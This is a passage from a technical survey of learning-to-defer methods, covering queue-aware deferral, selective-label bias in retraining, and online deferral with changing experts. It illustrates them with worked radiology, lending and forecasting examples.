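In an example from Lykouris and Weng, text posts are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, while 95% of videos are harmful. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video. The system therefore gets no evidence that videos are harmful and keeps them all. To prevent this, Lykouris and Weng reserve one place in the queue for a post whose review would improve later decisions, and give that post priority.

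Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study the same difficulty with a large language model that answers questions. Each answer comes with a confidence level, based on how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The system either accepts the answer or adds the question to a queue for experts. The cost in each round is

$$c_{\text{hold}}\,B+c_{\text{exp}}\,A+c_e\,(1-A)(1-Y)$$

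where $B$ is the number of questions waiting, $A$ is 1 if the system defers, and $Y$ is 1 if the model's answer is right. The three constants are the cost of keeping a question waiting for one round, the fee for an expert's review and the cost of a wrong answer. The best policy defers when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the fee plus the extra waiting that the question will cause.

The cutoff for deferring falls quickly as the queue grows. In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. With these values, the system should defer an answer in the last round if its chance of being right is below 69% when the queue is empty, 35% when four questions are waiting, and 9% when seven are waiting.

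To avoid trusting the model too soon, KL-PBD assumes the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far. For a system that expects 100,000 questions, if 9 of the first 10 reviewed answers at some confidence level were right, it assumes an accuracy of about 15%. After 90 right out of 100, it assumes about 68%. It therefore keeps deferring, if the queue allows, until it has enough evidence to stop.

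Saketos and colleagues prove that KL-PBD's total regret grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so the average regret per question shrinks towards zero. They measure regret against a policy that is given the model's accuracy from the start and has the same queue. The guarantee holds only if the model's accuracy at each confidence level and the pattern of expert availability stay the same over time.

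They tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical exam questions, using the known answers in place of experts. On the medical questions, the models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. The larger of the two models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its attempts agreed. A policy that used the confidence without correcting it had 20 to 65 times the regret of a less cautious version of KL-PBD. On the mathematics problems, where confidence was more informative, the same policy did about as well as KL-PBD itself.

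Like Lykouris and Weng, Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. The model errs on 25% of the hard films in the X-ray service, so both methods would treat a radiologist as 25 percentage points more accurate than the model on those films. She is actually 13 points more accurate, so both methods would send her too many films. If a less accurate radiologist who read just as quickly replaced her, the queue would stay the same and neither method would change its cutoff.

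## How do missing and AI-influenced outcomes distort retraining?

When staff change, the recent records available for retraining have already been shaped by the old policy, because it selected which cases each person saw.

### Two gaps in the records

To score an expert on a case, an operator needs both the expert's answer and the true answer. The expert's answer is missing whenever the model decided the case, and the true answer is missing whenever the decision prevented anyone from finding it out. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a hospital may never learn whether a patient it didn't test had the disease.

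| What happened | Expert's answer | True outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expert approves a loan | Known | Known later |
| Expert refuses a loan | Known | Never known |
| Model approves a loan | Missing | Known later |
| Model refuses a loan | Missing | Never known |

The bank can score the expert only on loans she approved herself. It could fill in her missing answers by asking her to review cases the model decided, but it can't later recover the missing outcomes of refused loans.

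### How a policy confirms itself

In the X-ray service, missing expert answers are enough to keep an outdated policy in place. For example, the radiologist's accuracy on routine films rises from 92% to 98%, above the model's 96%.

1. At launch, her records put her at 92% on routine films, so the policy gives all of them to the model.
2. From then on she reads only hard films, and the service collects no new answers from her on routine ones.
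3. She improves to 98%, but the only estimate on file is still 92%.
4. The operator retrains the policy. The new records confirm that the model gets 96% of routine films right, which is more than 92%, so the policy stays as it was.

Waiting for more data doesn't help. Another year of films makes the estimate of the model's accuracy more precise and adds nothing about hers.

Discarding the old records doesn't help either. The policy would then have to estimate her accuracy on routine films from her 88% accuracy on hard ones. Coding her missing answers as "not right" also distorts training. In Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the term that rewards deferral counts only when the expert was right, so the policy would train as if she had misread all 700 routine films.

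The loop preserves underestimates of an expert and corrects overestimates. Suppose the model is right on 75% of one type of film, and the operator decides whether to defer those films to a new radiologist after she has read 20 of them. If her true accuracy is 80%, she has about a 20% chance of getting 14 or fewer right. The policy then stops deferring these films to her, so nobody discovers the mistake. If her true accuracy is 70%, she has about a 42% chance of getting 15 or more right. The policy then defers films it should have left with the model, but her answers on the next few hundred will reveal the mistake. Over many staff changes, a service that learns this way will tend to defer too little.

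Fatigue can produce the same loop within a day, since a policy that stops deferring to a tired expert gets no evidence that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues trained their recurrent network without such gaps. It received the expert's result at every step, even on cases that a working policy would have assigned to the model.

### Why accuracy on known outcomes is misleading

Missing outcomes cause a different error, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only if the judge releases him. Write $D=1$ for a case whose outcome becomes known and $D=0$ for the rest. Testing a model $h$ on the known outcomes measures

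$$P\big(h(X)\neq Y\mid D=1\big)\quad\text{rather than}\quad P\big(h(X)\neq Y\big)$$

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) explains that cases with recorded outcomes can differ from the full population even with unlimited data, because the decision that determined whether an outcome was recorded depended on factors also related to the outcome. The resulting error in a retrained model is hardest to correct if the decision-maker used information that is not in the dataset.

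For example, suppose 200 loan applicants look identical on paper, and 80 of them would default. A loan officer interviews them all and approves 100, of whom 15 default. Of the 100 she refuses, 65 would have defaulted. A model trained on the approved loans predicts a 15% default rate for this profile. If the bank then uses the model and approves all 200, 40% default.

Lenders seem to face this problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants gave systematically wrong estimates of how accurate and fair credit algorithms were for all applicants.

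Selective labels can also make a worse expert look better. Suppose a stricter officer replaces the first one and approves only 50 of the same 200 people, and 4 of those 50 default.

| | Approved | Repaid | Accuracy on known outcomes | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 100 | 85 | 85% | 75% |
| Stricter replacement | 50 | 46 | 92% | 61% |

The replacement refuses 74 people who would have repaid, but those mistakes never appear in her record. A policy retrained on known outcomes would treat her as the better judge and might well send her more applicants. Similarly, if a medical dataset counts untested patients as healthy, a doctor who orders few tests appears to be right about nearly everyone she sends home.

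### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction, which compares a model with human decision-makers without guessing the missing outcomes. It relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others, as when a bank randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two officers and one officer approves more than the other.

| | Approved | Refused | Defaults among the approved |
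|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient officer | 800 | 200 | 120 |
| Strict officer | 600 | 400 | 60 |

To compare a model with the strict officer, the bank takes the lenient officer's 800 loans, ranks them by the model's risk estimates and removes the riskiest 200. This leaves 600 loans, the same number the strict officer approved, and the bank knows how all of them turned out. If 40 of the 600 defaulted, the model chose better than the strict officer.

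More exactly, the lenient officer and the model together chose better. She had already refused 200 people, perhaps because of something she noticed in an interview, and the model might have approved some of them. The method also can't test approval rates above 80%, because nobody has approved that large a share of applicants. If the lenient officer has handled few cases, the result will be imprecise.

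*The Selective Labels Problem* applied contraction to data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. According to Chen and colleagues, research using this method on bail decisions found that algorithms could do better than some judges at reducing reoffending.

Chen and colleagues set out what such comparisons assume. They treat the choice of officer as an instrumental variable, a term from economics for something that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. This involves three conditions:

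- Officers must differ in how readily they approve similar applicants.
- Among applicants with the same recorded details, the choice of officer must be unrelated to anything else that affects repayment. Random assignment guarantees this.
- The officer must affect the recorded outcome only by approving or refusing.

The last condition could fail if one officer also helps her borrowers manage their payments. In medicine, it could fail if the doctor who decides to test a patient also treats him.

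A deferral policy can make these comparisons impossible. If the policy sends every applicant of a certain kind to the same officer, the bank cannot compare her decisions on them with anyone else's. A bank that used to assign applicants at random loses this evidence when it adopts such a policy. Staff turnover restores some of it, because a successor decides similar cases. But comparing an officer with her successor assumes that applicants and the economy were much the same in both periods.

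### What reweighting and bounds can recover

A standard correction for missing outcomes is to give more weight to known cases that resemble the missing ones. If officers approve a quarter of applicants with a certain profile, each approved applicant with that profile counts four times. In general, the weight is

$$\frac{1}{P(D=1\mid x)}$$

This weighting works if the recorded details explain who gets approved, apart from chance. They don't in the example of 200 applicants with identical records, because the first officer chose whom to approve by interview. She approved half, so each of her loans would count twice, and the bank would expect 30 defaults among the 200 instead of the true 80. Giving the approved half more weight doesn't make it representative of all the applicants.

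A deferral policy leaves some expert answers missing. It chooses which cases the expert sees using only recorded information, so unrecorded information, such as an interview, cannot affect which answers are missing. But the expert never reads routine films, so there are no expert answers on those films to weight more heavily in retraining.

Bounds avoid any assumption about what the refused applicants are like. The bank works out the share of all applicants who would default if every refused applicant would have repaid, and then the share if every one would have defaulted. For the lenient officer's 1,000 applicants, the range is 12% to 32%. For the strict officer's, it is 6% to 46%. Random assignment means that both officers saw the same mix of applicants, so the true share must lie in both ranges:

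$$\max(12\%,\,6\%)\;\leq\;P(\text{default})\;\leq\;\min(32\%,\,46\%)$$

The second officer's records therefore help narrow the estimate, even though she also refused people. With only the strict officer's records, the bank could only place the figure between 6% and 46%.

Getting a single figure requires a further assumption. For every hundred applicants, the lenient officer approved 20 more people than the strict one and had 6 more defaults, so the extra people defaulted at a rate of 6/20, or 30%. If they are typical of all applicants, 30% is also the overall default rate. But applicants officers disagree about are more likely to be borderline cases. An overall rate of 30% would also mean that 180 of the 200 people the lenient officer refused would have defaulted. Chen and colleagues prove that the ratio gives the correct overall rate only if the difference an officer makes to someone's chance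 of approval is unrelated to that person's unrecorded risk, which they consider often implausible.

They therefore also developed a method that trains a model to do as well as possible in the worst case the bounds allow. For example, if the bounds on a group's default rate were 30% and 80%, the model would predict default. Predicting default would be a mistake if the true rate were 30%, but a smaller mistake than predicting repayment if the true rate were 80%.

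To test it, they took 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, simulated ten officers and hid the outcomes of the loans those officers refused. Training with bounds worked better than training on the visible outcomes alone, and its advantage grew as the officers relied more on unrecorded information. Reweighting did about as well as making no correction. The bounds also worked better than the single-figure method even when that method's assumption was true, perhaps because the ratio is hard to estimate reliably. A real lender had already approved all of these loans, so the test left out the applicants whom real lenders turn down.

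More recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues provides statistically efficient ways to evaluate AI when people make the decisions and demonstrates them on a criminal justice case. According to D’Amour (2025) in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the main difficulty is having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it would replace.

### When nobody could have observed the outcome

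All these methods need some known outcomes for each kind of case. If every officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, contraction has no such loans to rank, and reweighting would divide by zero. The bounds still hold, but they run from 0% to 100%.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such cases are common, because the easiest decisions often hide the outcome. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants can score them only by extrapolating from people accused of other offenses. The paper also points out that learning to defer can't work in the usual way on these cases, since nobody can measure how accurate either the person or the model is.

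One remedy is to trust experts where they agree. The method first trains a model to predict the human decision, which is always recorded. Where the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below 5%, the method treats the experts' judgement as the true answer. It then reweights the remaining cases in the usual way.

They tried this on data from the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014. If staff had not investigated a referral, the county did not know whether authorities later placed the child outside the home. On the real data, adding the staff's judgements made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because there were few referrals that staff almost always turned down.

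In a second version, the researchers altered the data so that staff turned down many more referrals and were right about all of them. A model trained only on the investigated referrals then did very badly on those that staff had turned down, and training on the augmented data corrected the problem. The failure did not show up when they tested the model on investigated referrals alone, which are all that a real agency would have. Because the altered data made staff right by design, this test couldn't show what happens when staff agree on something false. The researchers leave shared misconceptions and biases to future work.

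This remedy can help train a model, but the operator can't use it to measure an expert's accuracy. If the operator assumes that an expert is right wherever she and her colleagues agree, her accuracy on those cases is 100% by definition. The remedy also doesn't help with routine films that only the model reads, because no human has judged them.

*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) notes that the common practice of updating a model only on accepted people may be suboptimal, because outcomes for rejected people are not observed. Some algorithms therefore explore, deliberately accepting some people they would otherwise reject in order to learn their outcomes.

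### Treating decisions as the truth

Some services appear to have no missing outcomes because they store decisions as the true answers. Suppose the X-ray service records the radiologist's report as the truth for the films she reads and the model's answer for the others. Its records will then show that all 1,000 films were read correctly, although 64 were not. Retraining on these records would confirm any policy, because they count every decision as correct, whoever made it.

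*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) studies what happens when an organisation keeps retraining a model on such records. In its example, a healthcare company trains a model on doctors' diagnoses because finding out the true diagnosis would cost too much. The company gives the model to doctors, then trains the next version on the diagnoses they make with its help. The doctors decide every case, so the model is advising them rather than deferring to them.

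Let $u_t$ be the quality of the model in round $t$, measured against the truth, which the company can't see. Doctors who use that model produce decisions of quality $\Delta(u_t)$. If the next model copies their decisions perfectly, then

$$u_{t+1}=\Delta(u_t)=u_t+\delta(u_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is how much the doctors improve on the model's answers, or worsen them if $\delta$ is negative. Sühr and colleagues call $\Delta$ the collaborative characteristic function. Quality never falls from one round to the next if people never make the model's answers worse, and it never rises if they never make them better. In both cases it eventually reaches a stable point, where $\delta$ is zero and further retraining changes nothing. This is because quality has a maximum and a minimum, and the company ignores changes below a certain size, so quality can rise or fall only a finite number of times.

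People may also improve some models and worsen others, and then there can be several stable points. Suppose doctors improve any model that is right more than 80% of the time and worsen any that is right less often. If a company starts at 82%, its models will get better with each round, but if it starts at 78%, they will get worse. The company can't tell whether its models are improving, because it judges each one by how well it matches the doctors' latest decisions, and every version matches them perfectly.

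A made-up example shows how a staff change could lower quality unnoticed. Suppose the question is yes or no, and doctors correct 30% of the model's wrong answers and spoil 3% of its right ones. Quality is stable when corrections and new errors balance:

$$0.30\,(1-u)=0.03\,u$$

This gives $u=91\%$. If new doctors correct only 15% of wrong answers and wrongly change as many right ones as before, the stable point drops to 83%, and quality declines towards it with each retraining. Doctors overrule the model in 5.5% of cases before the change, 4.1% just after it and eventually 5.0%. Because this share stays below its original level, an operator who took disagreement as a sign of trouble would not notice the decline.

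Under strict deferral, the expert never sees the cases the model keeps, so $\delta$ is zero on those cases and every level of quality is a stable point. If the service stores the model's answers as the truth and retrains on them, it reproduces the model's existing errors and has no way to remove them.

### An experiment with packing problems

Sühr and colleagues measured part of this curve with real people, using the knapsack problem because it is hard for people but has a known best answer. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and had three minutes to choose the most valuable set that stayed within a weight limit. The researchers scored each answer by its value as a percentage of the best possible value.

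Researchers recruited 1,408 people in the UK, gave each ten problems and analysed the results of 1,289. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from one of six models of different quality. These are the results for people who worked alone and those who saw suggestions from the weakest or the strongest model.

| Model | Participants | Quality of the suggestions | Quality of participants' answers |
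|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | – | 90.9% |
| Weakest | 64 | 71.7% | 89.4% |
| Strongest | 191 | 92.0% | 92.6% |

People improved greatly on the weakest model, but their answers were still 1.5 points worse than those of people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.147). They improved on the strongest model by only about half a point, which was not significantly different from zero, so Sühr and colleagues treat 92% as a stable point. The combined results for the six models suggest that a company starting anywhere between 72% and 92% would end up near 92%. Most of the improvement would come early, since a company that started with the weakest model would reach about 89% with its second version. After all the retraining, the team would be only about a point or two better than people working without a model.

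Participants could have done better by choosing the more valuable of their own answer and the model's. The screen displayed both values, yet some people submitted an answer worth less than the model's suggestion. When the model was better, participants followed it more often, but when they departed from it they were more likely to submit a worse answer. A radiologist has no display showing how good each diagnosis is, so she might add less to a good model than these participants did.

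Bonuses for good answers made little difference to the scores of people working without a model. They scored 89.7% with no bonus and between 88.6% and 90% with bonuses of 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%. The researchers didn't vary the bonus for people who had a model, so they don't know whether money would make people check its suggestions more carefully.

The result also depends on how one measures quality. If only perfect answers count, people working alone succeeded about 20% of the time, and participants improved significantly on all six models. By that measure, there was no stable point in the range tested, and further rounds of retraining would keep helping.

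The experiment did not run the retraining loop. Each participant used one model, and the researchers trained all six models on perfect solutions instead of people's answers. They acknowledge that models trained on human answers would probably follow a different path. Models also copy decisions imperfectly. At 92%, people add about half a point, so if each new model falls short of the decisions it learned from by more than that, quality will decline and settle at a lower level. When the researchers later trained models on participants' answers, their quality varied widely.

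Sühr and colleagues advise companies to have outside experts verify diagnoses or to follow up with patients, and at least to train only on decisions they have good reason to trust. But the decisions that are easiest to trust are probably those on easy cases, so training only on them would create another set of selective labels.

### Learning from the same experts who receive the cases

Deferral systems can have this problem from the start if no independent answers exist. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives the example of a company that wants to automate part of its hiring but has no suitable training data. The company asks a few employees to judge the first applicants, trains a model and a deferral policy on their judgements, and gradually hands more decisions to the model. The same employees still judge the difficult applicants.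 Keswani and colleagues call this a closed pipeline because the people who receive deferred cases also supply the "true" answers.

Training a deferral policy normally gives more weight to experts who were right and less to those who were wrong. A closed pipeline uses the combined answer of the experts and the model in place of the true outcome, so training gives more weight to experts who agree with that answer.

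Suppose eight radiologists read films with a subtle kind of fracture, and six of them always miss it. If the majority answer is used as the label, the six are marked correct and the two who find the fracture are marked wrong. After retraining, the policy sends such films away from the two people who can read them. A new radiologist who recognises the fracture would also be marked wrong, and the more skilled she is compared with the department, the worse her record would be.

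Keswani and colleagues show how bias can persist in the same way. In their example, some experts are biased against one group of people and the rest against another. Each expert is always right about the group she is not biased against, and right only half the time about the other. Let $\alpha$ be the share biased against group 0, with $\alpha$ above one half. If the policy begins by choosing one expert at random for each case, its accuracy is

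$$\text{group 1: }\;\alpha+\tfrac12(1-\alpha),\qquad \text{group 0: }\;(1-\alpha)+\tfrac12\alpha$$

The initial accuracy gap between the groups is $\alpha-\tfrac12$, where $\alpha$ is the share of experts biased against group 0. If that share is 80%, the system starts out 90% accurate for group 1 and 60% for group 0. Keswani and colleagues prove that training on the pipeline's own answers does not reduce this gap, no matter how many rounds it runs. Some experts in the pool judge group 0 perfectly, but the pipeline has no independent evidence of who they are.

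Their solution starts with outside information about who is likely to be good at what, such as an employee's field or background. The policy uses this to choose experts for the first cases, so the first answers it learns from are more accurate. One version uses the information only to set up the initial policy, and another moves more gradually from the initial policy to the learned one. They report accurate and unbiased results on two tasks.

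The outside information has to be roughly right, since the pipeline can't check it against the truth. It also describes particular people, so when one of them leaves, the operator needs the same kind of information about the replacement before she starts. Otherwise, the policy will score her by how closely she agrees with her remaining colleagues.

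## Can a deferral policy learn while experts come, go and change?

Retraining can't recover answers that nobody gave, such as a radiologist's readings of films that were sent only to the model. A policy that learns while in use can collect some of these answers through exploration, which means sending a few cases to an option that looks worse. Exploration causes some extra errors but may improve later routing.

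### One case at a time

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* treats the problem as a series of rounds, each with three steps:

1. A case arrives, with a list of the experts who are available.
2. The policy either gives one of the possible answers itself or sends the case to one of those experts.
3. The policy receives the result of that choice: whether the answer was right, and what it cost.

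The deferral policy learns nothing about the options it didn't choose. This is called bandit feedback, after a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine he plays. If the model answers a question with four possible answers and is wrong, the policy doesn't learn which of the other three was right.

Unlike the learner in these rounds, a hospital can run the model on every film, including those the radiologist reads, so it can always score the model once the true diagnosis is known. It lacks only the radiologist's answers on the films the radiologist doesn't read. In the rounds, each result also arrives before the next case, but a hospital may wait months to confirm a diagnosis.

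### Scores, random choices and weighted results

The method keeps a set of weights for each possible answer and each expert. The score of option $a$ on case $x$ is $w_a\cdot x+b_a$, and the policy usually takes the available option with the highest score. To explore, it sometimes picks an option at random. If $K_t$ options are available in round $t$, the chance of choosing option $a$ is

$$q_t(a)=(1-\gamma_t)\,\mathbb{1}[a=a_t^*]+\frac{\gamma_t}{K_t}$$

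where $a_t^*$ is the highest-scoring option and $\gamma_t$ is the share of random choices.

Options that the policy rarely chooses produce few results, so the method weights each result by $1/q_t(a)$, the same correction as for missing outcomes. A result from an expert who had a 2% chance of receiving the case counts 50 times. This importance weighting gives the right average over many rounds, but one lucky or unlucky answer can change the estimate a lot.

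The method then takes a gradient step, a small change to the weights that would have reduced the loss on that case. The loss resembles Mozannar and Sontag's, with one term for the true answer and one for each available expert. An absent expert's weights don't change, so an expert who returns from leave has the same weights as before.

The policy explores less over time. In the general version, $\gamma_t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, capped at one half, so the policy makes 10% of its choices at random around the 1,000th case and 1% around the millionth.

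### What the regret bounds promise

Regret is the policy's total expected loss minus that of the best fixed rule, chosen in hindsight. Over $T$ cases, the expected regret is at most of the order

$$(BN^{3/2}\rho+1)\,T^{2/3}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible answers plus the number of experts, $B$ limits the size of the weights, and $\rho$ limits the size of the numbers that describe a case. Total regret can keep growing, but regret per case shrinks towards zero. Halving the bound on regret per case takes about eight times as many cases.

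The bound is not very informative about a policy's early months. With two possible answers and one expert, $N=3$. If we set $B=3$, which is enough to represent the ideal scores for any single case, and $\rho=1$, its minimum, the bound is about $16.6\,T^{2/3}$ times an unstated constant. Even if that constant were 1, the bound would exceed the number of cases until there had been about 4,600. The policy may do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

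These figures come from the current version of *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives a simpler bound, proportional to $N\,T^{2/3}$. In the current version, doubling the number of options multiplies the main term by about 2.8 instead of 2, and the result requires that one fixed set of weights achieve the lowest possible training loss on every case.

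Under a further condition, the bound improves to the order of

$$BN^{3/2}\rho\sqrt{T}+B^2N^3\rho^2$$

so that halving the regret per case eventually takes only four times as many cases. The condition is that one option dominates on every case. Give each possible answer its chance of being right, and each available expert her chance of being right, less an allowance for her fee. The best option must hold at least $1-1/\sqrt{T}$ of the total, which is 99% for 10,000 cases.

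This condition rules out nearly every situation where deferral is useful. The probabilities of the possible answers already add up to 1, so an expert's share of the total can never exceed half. The condition can therefore hold only if the model is almost certain and any available experts are almost always wrong or too expensive. The researchers call it a theoretical regime and don't claim that their experiments satisfy it. For a service with useful experts, the relevant rate is $T^{2/3}$.

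### Drift and the fixed rule

A policy can have no regret relative to the best fixed rule and still respond badly to change. Suppose the X-ray service reads 2,000 films, 600 of them hard. Halfway through, the radiologist's accuracy on hard films falls from 88% to 70%, while the model's stays at 75%. Sending her all the hard films gives 474 correct readings, and leaving them all to the model gives 450. If nothing in the input reveals the change, the best fixed rule is to send them all to her. A policy that switched to the model when her accuracy fell would get 489 right, so a policy that only matched the fixed rule would make 15 more errors.

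*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* allows for drift by including the state of the system in the input, with the round number if necessary, so a single rule could switch halfway through. But each score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a rule that uses only the round number can represent a steady decline but not an accuracy that drops every afternoon and recovers overnight. Representing that cycle would need an input such as the hour of the shift. EDA-L2D, which gives each time step its own deferral score, can represent such a cycle if it repeats.

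Replacement is easier, because the operator can register the new radiologist as a separate expert. Her weights start at zero, and $N$ increases by one.

The researchers chose a fixed rule as the standard because a rule that could change without limit could match even randomly generated answers, and no policy could do as well. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) argues that regret benchmarks from adversarial bandits, including those that allow some switching, are uninformative or inadequate for deferral.

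The method keeps adjusting its weights, so it may follow a change that the theorem doesn't cover. But it will do so more slowly the longer it has been running, because it explores less and takes smaller gradient steps. The step at the millionth case is a hundredth the size of the step at the 1,000th. If a radiologist changed in her fifth year, the routing would therefore adjust much more slowly than if she changed in her first month.

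### Experiments with drifting experts

The main test used three simulated experts and 100,000 news articles on four topics. Each expert began with perfect knowledge of two topics and guessed at random on the others. Over the run, each expert's knowledge gradually moved to a different pair of topics. Each expert's chance of being available started at 70% and drifted randomly.

The policy continued to send articles to experts who were right about them. Its loss stayed stable and its accuracy rose while the experts changed. The paper plots these results as curves but gives no number for how much accuracy a faster policy could have gained. The experts also changed slowly, and the baseline was easy to beat because it chose among the available options at random. The experiments used a different rule for the size of the gradient steps than the proofs did. The policy also explored a lot, making about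 6% of all choices at random.

Another test used human labels of everyday images but kept expertise and availability fixed. The researchers pooled people's labels into three groups, drew each "expert" answer at random from one group, and added errors until the experts were right 43% to 45% of the time. The learned policy reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a baseline that deferred to a random expert whenever the model's confidence fell below 50%.

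The learned policy deferred about 95% of images, and the baseline about 55%. The baseline's figures imply that its model was right on nearly nine in ten of the images it didn't defer. The learned policy chose well between experts, but it apparently made little use of a model that did well on many images. No real person's accuracy changed in any of these tests.

### Forecasters whose errors move together

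*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that predicts a number, such as tomorrow's demand. The system can issue its own forecast or pay for an expert's forecast. The true value becomes known after every round, whichever forecast the system used. An archive also records what every available expert predicted in the past.

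Their method, L2D-SLDS, learns from the archive how the experts' forecasts move together. It assumes that some influences affect all the experts, others affect only one, and the whole pattern can switch between several hidden regimes. Consulting one expert then provides information about the rest. Within a regime, if expert $k$ gives forecast $d_k$, the expected forecast of expert $\ell$ changes from $\mu_\ell$ to

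$$\mu_\ell^{+}=\mu_\ell+\frac{\sigma_{\ell k}}{\sigma_{kk}}\,(d_k-\mu_k)$$

where $\sigma_{kk}$ is the variance of $k$'s forecast and $\sigma_{\ell k}$ is the covariance between the two. For example, suppose the two forecasts are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.6. If $k$ comes in 2 units higher than expected, the expected forecast of $\ell$ rises by 1.2 units and its variance falls by 36%, although nobody consulted $\ell$. The method can update its estimate of an absent expert in the same way.

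L2D-SLDS always takes the option with the lowest expected cost and never explores. Montreuil and colleagues prove that its regret can still grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even against a rule that may switch experts every round, which is a much more demanding standard than the best fixed rule. The proof requires accurate models of how the forecasts behave. It also requires either that good models can be told from bad ones using the archive, or that the options' cost differences can be learned from the results seen in use. The method doesn't refit the structure it learned from the archive, so it might not detect when an expert changes in a new way, unrelated to the outcomes or to her colleagues' forecasts.

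The researchers tested the system on time series from Delhi, Jena and Melbourne, with four forecasting programs as the experts. Its score (squared error plus fees, so lower is better) was 1.2%, 9.6% and 1.7% lower than that of the best of eight bandit methods. Adding exploration made the system worse on all three datasets. When the researchers withdrew experts for a while on the Jena data, the system scored 2.906 if it kept track of the absent experts and 2.915 if it reset them, while the best bandit method tested scored 3.089. Remembering absent experts therefore accounted for little of the system's advantage over that method.

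Unlike these forecasters, a hospital's radiologists may have no archive of films that several of them have read. Without one, the hospital can't estimate how their errors are correlated.

### Correcting an expert's answer

An expert who is always wrong in the same way can still be useful. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are 2 degrees too high on average, with a random error of variance 1. Its mean squared error is $2^2+1=5$. If the system's own forecast has a mean squared error of 3, an ordinary deferral policy would never consult the weather model. Subtracting 2 degrees from the model's forecasts reduces its error to 1, so consulting it is worthwhile at any fee below 2.

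If $h$ is the system's own prediction and $M$ is the expert's answer, the final prediction is

$$\hat y=M+\Delta(M-h)$$

The policy chooses the expert and the correction function $\Delta$ before it receives the answer. In the experiments, $\Delta$ is a cubic curve, so the size of the correction can depend on how much the expert disagrees with the system.

An expert's early results look worse than her later ones will, because the policy hasn't yet learned how to correct her answers. If the policy stops consulting her for that reason, it loses the answers it needs to improve the correction. The method, Response-Aware UCB, therefore favors experts it knows little about by subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from their estimated error. It combines a correction learned from each expert's own answers with one learned from everyone's, so it has a starting point for newcomers.

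Montreuil and colleagues prove that total regret, measured against a policy that always picks the best expert and correction for each case, grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}\log(T+1)$. The guarantee covers experts who leave and return, but only if the same fixed model still describes their best corrections when they return. It doesn't cover an expert whose bias changes for reasons that don't appear in the input.

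On one synthetic and three weather data streams, the method's cost was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven methods that use answers unchanged. Most of this advantage probably comes from the corrections, because another routing method given the same corrections did equally well on three of the four streams. All the experts were forecasting programs or simulated sensors.

The correction method assumes that consulting an expert doesn't change how she answers, and these tests couldn't show how that assumption might fail with people. A radiologist who learns that the system subtracts six months from all her estimates of children's bone age may start adding six months. She might also object to signing a report that contains a number she didn't give.

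### What exploration costs

Suppose the X-ray service explores by sending the radiologist 5% of the 700 routine films in every 1,000. She is right on 92% of these films and the model on 96%, so she misreads an expected 2.8 of the 35 she is sent, compared with 1.4 for the model. Exploration therefore adds an expected 1.4 errors per 1,000 films.

By exploring, the service could discover that she has improved to 98% on routine films, and sending them to her would then add 14 correct readings per 1,000 films. She would have to read about 200 routine films before a lead of 2 points over the model was twice its standard error. At 35 routine films per 1,000 films, this takes about 5,700 films. If she is still at 92%, exploring causes about 8 extra errors over that period. If she has improved, it causes none, because she reads routine films better than the model.

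The random choices in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* would cause far more errors. They cover every possible answer, so with one expert available, the method explores by picking equally among "abnormal", "healthy" and the radiologist. At a 5% rate, about 12 routine films per 1,000 would get the diagnosis the model considers less likely, which is nearly always wrong. In total, exploration would add about 11 errors per 1,000 films. The method makes these choices because its only feedback is whether the answer it gave was right. A hospital that eventually learns the true diagnosis can skip the random diagnoses and explore only by consulting the radiologist.

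The hospital can avoid even the 1.4 errors by having the radiologist read films only for practice and acting on the model's answer. If experts are already busy, the extra reading lengthens the kind of queue that Saketos and colleagues study.

A service whose experts keep changing can never stop exploring. At a constant 5% exploration rate, the 1.4 errors per 1,000 films continue indefinitely, so regret grows in proportion to the number of films. Regret per film approaches zero only if the exploration rate does too, but then late changes take a long time to find. Under the $t^{-1/3}$ schedule, after a million films the radiologist would receive only two or three exploratory routine films per 1,000, so collecting 200 readings would take more than 80,000 films.

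### When exploration is acceptable

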